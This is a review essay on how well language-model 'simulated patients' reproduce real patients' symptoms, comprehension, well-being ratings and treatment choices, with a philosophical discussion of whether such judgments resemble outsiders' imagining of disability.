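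The designer describes a situation, such as booking a hotel from a noisy office before a meeting, and can add a screenshot. The language model breaks the task into steps and rates features such as the amount of text, visual clutter and distractions from 0 to 100. The designer checks and corrects these ratings. The remaining steps don't use the language model. A conventional program goes through the task second by second, using fixed values for attention, working memory and reading difficulty. It has one set of values for general comparison, one informed by research on ADHD and one by research on dyslexia. Fixed rules then generate advice for the trouble spots, such as marking the required fields on a form more clearly.

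In the hotel example, the booking took 373 simulated seconds with the general settings, 389 with the dyslexia settings and 399 with the ADHD settings. The same inputs always give the same result, and the designer can trace each difference to a particular step and assumption, which would not be possible if a simulated user merely complained that the form was confusing.

The numbers are still guesses, because Beckefeld and Detjen chose the settings to fit the direction of published findings and did not calibrate them against the behavior of people with ADHD or dyslexia. They warn that precise scores with a diagnosis attached could reinforce stereotypes. Ten people with experience in software or interface design tried an early version and found it easy to understand, but this does not show whether its warnings match the problems neurodivergent users have.

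The outsider's assumptions therefore remain, but they are written down where a neurodivergent colleague could dispute them. VIP-Sim, a simulator of impaired vision for designers, addresses the same concern through participatory development, in which people with impaired vision help shape the tool. NeuroDivSim can flag a form that may overload someone's memory, but it cannot answer questions about what that person's life is like or what they would give up to change it.

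## Simulated patients compared with real ones

Studies that compare simulated patients with other groups cover subjects from single symptoms to whole lives. The comparison group is often members of the public, healthy people imagining an illness, or artificial patients generated from real patients' answers, rather than real patients. A model can match any of these groups without answering as real patients would.

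### Symptoms

On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Two people with a total of 18 can be in very different states. One might have six symptoms nearly every day and none of the other three, while the other has all nine on more than half the days. A simulation could produce the right totals but the wrong combinations of ratings.

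*The Average Patient* (2026) therefore compares simulated and real people with the same total score. The researchers told 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer as a person living with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression. They used similar prompts for seven other questionnaires, on problems such as anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and eating disorders. Most of the real answers came from surveys of the public. The main source for the PHQ-9 was an American health survey of 41,714 adults.

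Among real people with total scores from 15 to 24, about half reported all of the first eight symptoms (the ninth is thoughts of death or self-harm). Among simulated patients in the same range, at least 99 percent reported all eight, for every model. Two real people differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two simulated patients from the same model did.

One comparison group consisted of 2,359 patients aged 60 or over in rural China who were entering a trial of depression care. Simulated answers varied 3.2 to 8.2 times less than theirs. Among people with the same totals, 2.5 percent of these patients reported all nine symptoms, compared with 5.0 percent of Americans in the health survey. The two real samples differ in age and country as well as diagnosis, but the mismatch between simulated and real answers doesn't arise only because most of the other real respondents were not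 patients.

The researchers propose that a model answers each question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. A simulated patient with "moderate" depression would then answer 2 to every question, for a total of 18, although the official range for moderate depression is 10 to 14. The same rule gives totals of 9 for mild depression and 27 for severe. The models' median totals were 12 for mild, 17 for moderate and 25 for severe, so the rule fits moderate and severe depression better than mild.

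The rule also explains why the models left out some symptoms. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, 76 percent of real respondents reported fainting spells, compared with 21 percent of simulated patients with the same total scores. People don't usually associate fainting with the condition named in the prompt, so the typical answer is "not at all".

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, shows how little room this leaves for individual differences. If Π is the persona, X the completed questionnaire and X_k the answer to question k, then

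H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(X_k | Π).

The first term on the right is the amount of information from the persona that reaches the answers. If the persona specifies only one of four severity levels, this is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. All other variation must come from randomness in individual answers. That randomness averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, 0.29 bits each adds up to 2.6 bits, the same variety as six equally likely completed questionnaires. The equivalent number was 97 for the most varied model and between 1,300 and 12,500 for real people. These numbers are all upper limits, because correlations between answers reduce the variety.

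A longer persona allows simulated patients' answers to differ more, but the model may not use the extra information. One study gave models the intake forms of 400 counselling clients, which held enough information for every client to answer differently. Only 43 to 68 percent of the simulated PHQ-9 answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 percent among real people with the same total scores. Larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem, and none of the 52 configurations tested produced more than 57 percent of the real variation.

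This matters because developers test mental health assessment tools on simulated patients. When the researchers gave simulated patients real people's symptoms to act out, 18.8 percent of the first eight symptoms were absent across the patients. An assessment tool correctly identified 96 to 98 percent of the symptoms as present or absent, whereas a useless tool that reported every symptom as present would have scored 81 percent. Patients simulated from a severity label had almost every symptom, so the two tools would have scored about the same on them.

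### People told to feign an injury

Psychologists who want to detect false claims of illness tell healthy people to feign a disorder, then compare their answers with those of patients. These feigners have the same task as a simulated patient, which is to answer as if they had a condition they don't have, and they must rely on what they imagine or have heard about it. This makes them a direct human comparison for simulated patients, much like the outsiders who imitated group members in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

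*The Average Patient* uses data from a study in which university students rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress from 0 to 4. Sixty-nine of the students had been injured, most of them psychologically, and 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. Another 39 uninjured students were told that an injury would get them a tuition discount they weren't entitled to, and that no one would find out. The 17 models played all three roles.

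The feigners answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be due to chance. Models playing injured students did so at most 0.37 times as often. A statistical classifier could distinguish 16 of the 17 models, but not the feigners, from the injured students. This test was weak because it used only 14 to 24 injured students per model. The feigners' totals were no higher than the injured students', whereas 15 of the 17 models gave higher totals and more "extremely" answers when told to feign than when told to be injured.

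On this evidence, outsiders imitating patients resemble real patients more than models do. The outsiders don't share the models' excess of symptoms, so that excess doesn't count as misportrayal.

But the uninjured students who answered honestly also matched the injured students, giving 0.99 times as many "not at all" answers. They weren't imitating anyone, so this measure must reflect whether answers have a human pattern rather than how well someone imagines an injury. Comparing people with equal totals also hides the kind of mistake healthy people made about dialysis. The feigners' totals suggest they avoided that mistake, but they had a reason to seem believable, and a student can probably picture an injury more easily than years of dialysis.

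### Understanding a discharge summary

Many patients find it hard to understand their hospital discharge summary, which covers their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up care. Simulated patients could point out confusing passages before real patients receive the summary. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

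The comparison group was 99 people recruited through Prolific and told to imagine being a patient. Each participant read three of four real, anonymized summaries, which differed in length and difficulty, and answered eight questions about the content of each and two about how clear or difficult it seemed. The models answered the same questions in the role of personas described by age, sex, ethnicity, education and how often they visited a doctor or an emergency room. They gave ten answers to each question for each persona.

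Ma and colleagues measured the distance, in steps along the answer options, between the most common simulated answer and the most common human one. To see how much distance to expect between people, they repeatedly split each human group in half and compared the halves. The results by education were:

| | Content, less educated | Content, more educated | Clarity, less educated | Clarity, more educated |
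|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| Two halves of the human group | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

No model matched people as closely as people matched each other. The clarity figures are based on only eight questions (two for each summary), so moving one answer by one step changes them by 0.125. Most of the differences between the education groups are therefore hard to interpret, except Sonnet 4.5's gap of 0.88, which amounts to seven such steps.

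When Sonnet 4.5 answered as someone with little education, it tended to rate the summaries as unclear. Real participants without a college degree most often rated three of the four summaries "very clear". The gap was widest for the short, technical summary, where Sonnet 4.5's ratings were 1.5 steps away from those of less educated participants but exactly matched those of more educated ones. Its answers seem to reflect an assumption that people with little education would be confused. Some of the less educated participants may have understood less than they thought, but they were asked how clear the text seemed to them.

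Differences by sex were smaller and inconsistent. On the clarity questions, GPT-4.1's answers were further from men's than from women's (1.25 against 0.63), but the difference almost disappeared when Ma and colleagues compared all the answers instead of only the most common ones.

When asked about the content of three of the summaries, Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that it could identify details such as the diagnosis or the names of the medicines, but between 54 and 87 percent of the human participants said that the summary did not provide them. A simulated patient that finds details most people overlook is of little use for discovering what real patients will miss. Opus 4.6 did better on questions of this type, matching people's most common answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

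Ma and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that models simulate differences in education more reliably than differences in sex or use of health care. The most common answer was the same among more and less educated participants for 33 of the 40 questions, so a model could do fairly well even if it ignored education.

The comparison group is a larger limitation, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Only one participant was 65 or over, and 45 said they never went to an emergency room. Participants read about a stranger's stay in hospital. A real patient might be in pain or exhausted while reading, but would also know why they were admitted and which pills they were already taking. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a model could predict how members of the public read when they imagine being patients.

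### The weight of poor health in life satisfaction

General surveys include ill people who rate their own lives, so researchers can use them to check whether models give illness too much weight, as healthy people did when they imagined dialysis. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,000 World Values Survey respondents in each of 64 countries.

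Researchers gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B each respondent's answers on health, income, work, religion and many other subjects. Each model predicted how satisfied that person was with life. The predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to other respondents' actual life satisfaction, which the language models never saw.

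Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted the same equation to people's actual ratings of their life satisfaction and to each model's predictions. They used it to estimate the difference in life satisfaction between people in poor health and people in very good health who were alike in the other respects measured. People in poor health were less satisfied, and the difference was larger in the models' predictions than in the actual ratings.

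A chart in the paper shows these weights, so their direction is clearer than their exact ratio. But the spread of the predictions gives a rough minimum for the exaggeration. The same team's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), reports a standard deviation of 2.28 for the real ratings and between 1.07 and 1.36 for the predictions. If poor health lowered both by the same number of points, its effect relative to the spread would be at least 2.28/1.36 = 1.7 times as large in the predictions. It lowered the predictions by more points, so the true figure must be higher. For Llama, whose predictions had the smallest spread, the minimum is 2.1.

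The weight among real respondents may overstate how much illness affects life satisfaction. People in low spirits may rate both their health and their lives as worse, which would strengthen the association. The models' weight, which was higher still, would then overstate the effect even more.

We would expect this error from someone imagining illness from the outside, but the models also misjudged factors other than illness. They gave too much weight to unemployment, education and the importance of democracy, and too little to income and a sense of freedom and control over one's life. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on associations between words. For example, people write a lot about education as a route to a good life, but it has little connection with life satisfaction once income, health and marital status are taken into account.

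The researchers tested this explanation by giving the models fabricated research papers in which one absurd habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. The models then rated the life satisfaction of people with habits that the papers never mentioned and that fell between the two in meaning. Ratings from GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed gradually as the habits became less like the first and more like the second, and reversing the papers' findings reversed the pattern. Claude's ratings barely changed.

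If models treat similar wording as evidence of similar effects, they may rate sick people's lives too low because "very poor health" resembles other descriptions of misery. Healthy people imagining illness may make the same error for a different reason, such as the focusing illusion. No people made predictions from the same profiles, so the study cannot show whether the models exaggerated more or less than outsiders would. All four models are small or old by current standards.

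### Treatment choices

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose between described options that differ in several features, such as survival and cost. Each person answers a series of such questions, and researchers infer from the choices how much weight each feature carries. One common model is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

where P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, and V_A and V_B are the weighted sums of each option's features. Suppose an extra year of life has a weight of 0.5 and each $10,000 of cost a weight of −0.25. If A offers one more year than B and costs $10,000 more, the difference in value is 0.25, and the patient chooses A 56 percent of the time. The weights also imply that the patient would pay up to $20,000 for the extra year.

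In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and out-of-pocket cost. The researchers had real answers from people with a history of cancer, but used them to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

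GPT-4 was right 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Cheng and colleagues describe this as comparable to the accuracy of surrogate decision makers, the people who decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves. A surrogate is usually someone close to the patient, so this would make GPT-4 about as accurate as a well-informed outsider. The comparison is loose because surrogates' accuracy depends on the questions they are asked.

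GPT-4's accuracy rose from 53 percent with five example answers to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. With five examples, it did little better than guessing, despite what it had learned about cancer patients in training. Either that general knowledge helped little, or the questions were so finely balanced that answering them required knowledge of the particular patient.

The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) covers choices between donor kidneys, where patients' preferences varied more. The kidneys differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for the transplant. The study generated 605 synthetic patients from a statistical model of real patients' answers, drawing the weights each one gave these three features from the estimated range. Each synthetic patient made six choices. GPT-4 predicted one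 of the six correctly 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one of the others, 78.2 percent after seeing three and 80.0 percent after seeing all five.

Four more choices therefore added only 4.5 percentage points. Much of GPT-4's accuracy may come from predicting preferences that nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. Most people who have never needed a transplant would presumably guess these too.

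Both experiments tested GPT-4 against synthetic patients, which a statistical procedure generated from real patients' data. This protects privacy and lets researchers create as many cases as they need, but a synthetic patient has only the preferences that the procedure allows. If real patients refuse a kidney for a reason the procedure leaves out, such as a bad experience with an earlier transplant, GPT-4 never has to predict that refusal. The experiments also did not test whether GPT-4 could stand in for patients given only a label such as "has kidney disease", because it always saw some of the patient's own choices.

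### Choices between whole lives

The strongest result in favor of simulation comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 28 stories, each covering a fictional person's life up to death. In one, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. They varied the age at death from 60 to 90, the income, the year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health.

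A sample of 2,907 Americans, weighted to match the adult population, read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs and was asked to answer as an adult American, with no further description of the person. The human results were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have learned them in training.

Two people who read the same pair of stories agreed on which life they would choose 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first, so its answer predicted a person's choice better than another person's answer did.

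A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it doesn't know anyone's preferences better than they do. This is because one person is a poor guide to the majority, as in the study of toxic comments by Amin and colleagues. If 71 percent of people choose the same story in each pair, two random people will agree 59 percent of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular story will agree with a random person 71 percent of the time.

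Abdel Haq and colleagues allowed for this by having some people judge the same pair again four weeks later. These people chose the same story only 74 percent of the time, as would happen if they answered at random in 30 percent of cases. After removing this noise, the researchers estimated that on average 80 percent of people truly preferred one life and 20 percent the other. They estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 percent of pairs without reasoning and 92 percent with it. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points, but they suggest that the model had learned much of what Americans generally want from life.

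The researchers also used income to measure how much people and the model valued other features of a life. Their regression results imply the following differences in the model's valuations, compared with people's:

| | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| A longer life | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

Given the uncertainty, the first column may show no real difference. Reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing these trade-offs, and the model clearly placed too high a value on a longer life. The order of the stories also caused errors. People were slightly more likely to choose the story they saw first, but when GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it was more likely to choose the second, and the effect was five times as strong. Researchers who always put the same option first would get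 a badly distorted result.

The study is inconclusive on health, the feature of most interest here. A sentence about good health had 4.7 times as much influence on GPT-5.4's immediate choices as on people's, and 3.6 times as much when the model reasoned first. But the effect on people was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so these ratios could be far off. The sentences also described people who kept fit or were seldom ill, not life with a disability.

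Giving the model information about the respondents did not noticeably improve the results. Abdel Haq and colleagues told it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and in another test added the person's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, work and long life. GPT-5.4's success at choosing as a typical American would gives little reason to expect that it could choose as a blind American would.

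The human respondents were also imagining living a stranger's life, based on a few paragraphs. If a story had been about a blind person, most respondents would have judged blindness without having experienced it, and a model that predicted their choices well would have reproduced their mistakes. In the dialysis study, for example, a model that perfectly predicted healthy people's estimates would have been wrong about the patients' mood by just over a quarter of the scale.

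The result still matters because people often have to choose between lives they have not lived, such as when they pick a career or decide whether to have children. Their preferences before they choose are worth knowing. Most health services also rely on the values the public assigns to health states, and a model that accurately reproduces how outsiders imagine a condition would suit that purpose. The study supports this use much better than it supports simulating people who have lived with a condition.

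### The missing experiment on health-state values

No study appears to have asked language models to value EQ-5D health states both as patients and as members of the public, then compared the answers with real ones from both groups. Researchers have used models for other work on the EQ-5D questionnaire. *Utilizing LLMs to Enhance Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2025) describes a model that analyzed patients' comments and worded possible extra dimensions, such as fatigue and dietary restrictions. *Toward Automating the Selection of Articles Reporting EQ-5D Data* tests models that find relevant papers for literature reviews. Neither involves asking a model how good or bad a health state is.

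The missing experiment would give a model the same time trade-off questions under two instructions. In one, it would answer as a member of the public imagining a health state. In the other, it would answer as someone who has lived in that state for years. Suppose real members of the public value the state at 0.50 and people living in it value it at 0.70. Some possible results are:

| Model as the public | Model as a patient | What it would mean |
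|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | The model reproduces both groups' values |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | The patient persona adds nothing to the public's view |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | The patient persona makes the state seem even worse than the public imagines |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | The model gives a high value whomever it answers as |

Both instructions are necessary because a researcher who tested only the patient persona could not tell the first result from the last. The experiment would also need many health states, because a model trained on text about the disability paradox could add 0.20 whenever it answers as a patient. Its answers would then be right for this state but wrong wherever the gap between patients and the public is smaller, larger or reversed.

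Half of the human data already exists. According to ISPOR, researchers have used time trade-off interviews to value EQ-5D-5L states in more than 30 countries. In Britain, 1,102 of the 1,200 interviews took place by video call, so the procedure would be easy to adapt for a model given the interviewer's script. But many of these results are public, and a model may have been trained on them. A fair test would use values collected for the test and kept unpublished until the model had answered, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with their life stories.

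Patients' values would be harder to obtain, because a study would have to recruit enough people living in each health state. If individual values have a standard deviation of 0.3, a study would need about 560 patients and 560 members of the public to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.05, the average that Peeters reports for time trade-off. For a gap of 0.24, her figure for patients who valued their own health, about 25 in each group would be enough. A first study could therefore be fairly small if patients valued their own health and had conditions for which earlier research found a wide gap.

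## Is a simulated judgment a form of outside imagination?

The case against using simulated patients rests partly on an analogy until someone compares their health-state values with those of real patients. A model that answers as a blind woman seems to judge a life it has not lived, as sighted people have long done. If the analogy holds, researchers already know roughly how far to trust the model.

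The healthy people who imagined being on dialysis had never had the treatment, so they relied on a short description and their general beliefs about serious illness. Their estimates were too gloomy, and no patient could correct them before the researchers recorded them. The analogy therefore involves four features of outside imagination: no firsthand experience of the condition, reliance on general beliefs about it, predictable errors, and no correction by the person judged.

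The marks of outside imagination don't always occur together. A kidney nurse who has never been ill has no first-hand experience of dialysis, but her patients correct her ideas about it every day. Someone whose kidneys failed last week has the illness but can only imagine the third year of treatment. A simulated judgment might also have only some of the marks.

Calling a simulated judgment "imagination" need not imply that the model pictures anything. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* warns against anthropomorphizing models and distinguishes functional equivalence, in which a model's outputs resemble people's, from mechanistic equivalence, in which the processes producing those outputs are similar. The four marks concern a judgment's sources, errors and exposure to correction, so they can apply to a model whether or not anything inside it resembles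 imagining.

The argument for treating simulated judgments as outside imagination has four steps:

1. The model has not lived with the condition.
2. It builds its answer from text, much of it by outsiders.
3. Judgments built in this way err as outsiders' judgments do.
4. Simulated judgments therefore deserve no more trust than outsiders' judgments.

### Whether lived experience is necessary

A language model has never been blind, but people disagree about how much that matters when it simulates a blind person's judgment. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, gives the classic reason to think it matters a great deal. On his account, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by sonar. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to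 behave like a bat. Imagination draws on the imaginer's own experience, which limits what they can imagine.

Nagel thought the same problem arises between people. He believed, for example, that he could not access the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. But he treated access as a matter of degree. In a footnote, he pointed out that some blind people detect objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and suggested that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine having a bat's sonar.

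The philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary is closer to the case of a language model. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about color from books and television. It seems she will not know what it is like to see red until she sees it, however much she reads. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical.

Mary could still answer many questions about red correctly, such as whether people find it cheerful. The economist asks about years of life to learn how much better or worse a blind woman considers her life than a life with sight, not to get a description of blindness. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like.

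L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) started much of this debate. An experience is epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a child. On the standard theory, a rational choice requires multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Paul argues that people who have never had a child cannot do this, because they cannot assign a value to parenthood. In a review of the debate, also titled *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) writes that the argument assumes that people deliberate with values and probabilities, that the felt quality of an outcome matters to its value, and that the only proper way to assess that quality is to simulate the outcome in one's own mind.

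If Paul is right, the time trade-off is a problem for insiders as well as outsiders, because it requires both to compare two lives when most of them have lived only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that people who have always been sighted cannot appreciate what it is like to be blind, and people who have always been blind cannot appreciate what it is like to see. Only someone who has lost or gained sight has experienced both, and even then memory may mislead. The dialysis patients had once been healthy, and they still overestimated how good their mood would be with working kidneys. But insiders do know what life with the condition is like, which outsiders usually get wrong.

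Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject the assumption that people must simulate an experience to value it. In their main example, Mary reads about a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience that almost none of them has had before. Thousands have been inside, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what the experience is like, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too.

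Dougherty and colleagues describe two other ways to estimate the value of an unfamiliar experience. One is to watch how others behave, as when we see that a dog bounding along a beach is enjoying itself. The other is to compare the experience with similar ones. Someone who dislikes anchovies and soy sauce has reason to expect to dislike Vegemite, an intensely salty spread. A model has plenty of testimony and many written descriptions of behavior, but no tastes of its own to extrapolate from. This lack may matter less than it seems to if sighted people go wrong partly by extrapolating from their own lives.

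According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that people should make such personal choices authentically, by assigning the values themselves instead of borrowing other people's. That may be a good reply to someone deciding whether to have a child, but it has little force against a health economist, who isn't making a personal choice and wants to know what values other people assign.

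The same difference in purpose matters when people who have had an experience disagree about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses Paul's example of durian, a fruit that people either love or despise, to argue that testimony cannot convey how a newcomer will value a new taste. If half of all tasters love durian, a newcomer can only guess whether they will love it too, but a researcher who wants to know how tasters in general value it has learned something useful.

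The evidence on whether experience improves predictions is mixed. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than about familiar ones. But in the dialysis study, patients estimated mood on dialysis far more accurately than healthy people did. The first step of the argument is therefore true, but we cannot infer from it how wrong a simulated answer will be.

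### A well-read listener or unattributed hearsay

The main objection is to the argument's second step. A model's training text includes memoirs, blogs and forum posts by people who have the condition. A sighted person who imagines blindness may never have read any such accounts. The model might therefore be more like someone who has read what blind people say and reports it than someone who closes their eyes and guesses.

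Philosophers disagree about how much such a listener can learn. Faulkner (2022), in *Communicating your point of view*, considers the view that nobody can find out what giving birth is like by reading someone's account of it, which would limit the knowledge that testimony can provide. Cath, in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, notes that people nonetheless read books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to learn what going to war is like. In a later book, Cath (2024) traces the puzzle to two plausible ideas that are in tension: that knowing what something is like requires having experienced it, and that it requires knowing an answer to the question "What is it like?" A well-read listener might know an answer without having had the experience, and that may be enough for a health economist.

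However, a language model's training text comes with no guarantee that people who describe an experience have had it. The Mystery Closet was convincing partly because Mary knew that everyone who praised it had been inside. Suppose the flyer had mixed customers' ratings with guesses by passers-by, without labeling them. If customers rated the experience 9 out of 10, passers-by guessed 3, and passers-by supplied two thirds of the ratings, the average would be 5. Mary could read every rating and still not know that the customers' average was 9.

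If Wang and colleagues' explanation of misportrayal is right, training text is much like the mixed flyer, because online text seldom identifies its author. A simulated answer may draw heavily on blind people's testimony, but nobody can tell how many blind people contributed or how long they had been blind. Courts distrust hearsay partly because nobody can question the original speaker, and with a simulated answer nobody can even identify the original speakers.

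Some sentences, such as one that begins "Since I lost my sight", show that the writer is speaking from experience. But a persona prompt that just says "a blind woman" does little to steer the model toward that kind of text.

Even clearly labelled testimony may come from the wrong insiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Moss about childbirth. Suppose that half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should not expect a 50 percent chance of a miraculous experience. Similarly, people who went blind last month may value their lives differently from people who have been blind for decades, and those who write about blindness may not be typical of either group.

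Insiders' accounts may also reflect outsiders' ideas. The encyclopedia cites Barnes, who observes that disabled people can easily find the idea of a "brave inspiration" to apply to themselves, but not the idea of a thriving person with an unconventional body. Some disabled authors may therefore describe their lives in terms that came from nondisabled people, so text does not always divide neatly into inside and outside views. Simulated judgments draw on both general beliefs and testimony, in unknown proportions, so they only partly have the second mark of outside imagination.

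### Whether the errors are the same

The third step assumes that models go wrong in the same way as outsiders. Mackenzie and Scully (2007) offer one explanation of outsiders' errors in *Moral imagination, disability and embodiment*, arguing that people's own bodies limit what they can imagine and shape their assumptions about what a good life requires. For example, a person who walks everywhere may treat walking as essential. Mackenzie and Scully conclude that imagination should widen our sympathies but cannot put us in another person's place.

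This explanation does not apply directly to a model, which has no body to treat as the standard, but a model could still learn the resulting assumptions from people's writing. *Social Abjection and Our Ability to Imagine* (2023) replies to Mackenzie and Scully that an inability to imagine is not always what prevents people from understanding disabled lives. If social attitudes are part of the obstacle, models are more exposed to that part, because attitudes are easy to convey in writing.

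Other philosophers think better imagination could overcome much of the difficulty, for reasons that somewhat favor models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Arpaly's view that people misjudge unfamiliar experiences because important details don't occur to them. Few people, for example, have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. People are also overconfident in their imagination and so disregard testimony, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative. A model trained on many blind people's accounts might include details that a sighted person would overlook, such as how a screen reader changes a working day. But the encyclopedia considers this kind of reply weakest for the gain or loss of a sense, the case at issue here.

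The evidence on models' errors only partly supports the third step, because simulated answers resembled outsiders' imitations for some groups and questions but not others. Models made disabled people's lives sound too cheerful in posts but reported low life satisfaction for them in questionnaires. Students who feigned an injury resembled injured students more closely than models did. Researchers can partly predict the errors in simulated judgments, but these are often not the errors an outsider would make.

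This weakens the argument, but it doesn't make simulated judgments more useful, because inconsistent errors are harder to correct than consistent ones. If outsiders always valued blindness 0.2 lower than blind people do, a researcher could add 0.2 to their answers. If a model's answer was 0.2 too high in one format and 0.2 too low in another, the researcher would need blind people's answers to find the right correction for each format.

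### How much trust follows

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the other steps, because the source of a judgment does not settle whether it is accurate. People trust weather programs because their forecasts usually turn out right, even though the programs have no experience of weather. A simulated respondent with a good record on similar questions, among similar people, would also deserve more trust than an outsider's guess. But the argument does support giving a simulated patient's answer, by default, no more trust than an outsider's when there is no such record. The simulated answer may deserve less, because decades of research have at least shown how outsiders tend to err.

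The fourth mark, no correction by the person judged, depends on how researchers use a model. If a friend tells a blind woman that she would hate living alone, she can reply that she likes it. A simulated answer usually goes into an average without any blind person seeing it. But researchers could show the answers to blind people and then revise the answers, so this mark is easier to remove than the others.

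*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) provides evidence of how much the other person's own words can add. Its 25 experiments tested whether people understand others better when told to adopt the other person's perspective. Participants tried, for example, to read emotions from faces, detect fake smiles and lies, or predict a partner's preferences. Of 336 people who read about some of these tests, 68 percent expected the instruction to improve accuracy, but it reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The instruction made people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

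The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. It recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some wrote for five minutes about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the opinions. A control group used whatever method they liked.

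| | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Own estimate of number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Used any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Asked about all the opinions | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who asked about half the opinions became more accurate only on that half. The questions were unrelated by design, so knowing one answer did little to help predict another. With related questions, asking about some would presumably have helped with the rest. People hardly noticed the benefit of asking, and those who imagined their partner's day overestimated their own score the most.

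A persona prompt resembles the instruction to imagine, since it tells the model whose position to take but adds little information about that person. Jang and colleagues found a similar result for models, though the causes probably differ. GPT-4o's direct estimates predicted public opinion better than its personas did.

The experiments are a limited guide to illness. Romantic partners already know a lot about each other, and the control group was also guessing about another person's mind. People can also misreport their own opinions. Even so, a blind woman's answer about her own life gives a researcher information that imagining her life would not.

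### Three test cases

Imaginary cases can help show which of the four marks matter most. The table compares three such cases with an ordinary sighted person who imagines being blind.

| | Acquainted with blindness | Relies on general beliefs | Predictable errors | Open to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted person who imagines it | No | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Sighted scholar who has read everything blind people have written | No | Little | Some | If she asks blind people |
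| Model trained only on blind authors | No | Partly | Some | If researchers check its answers |
| Model that predicts every blind person's answer perfectly | No | Possibly | No | Nothing to correct |

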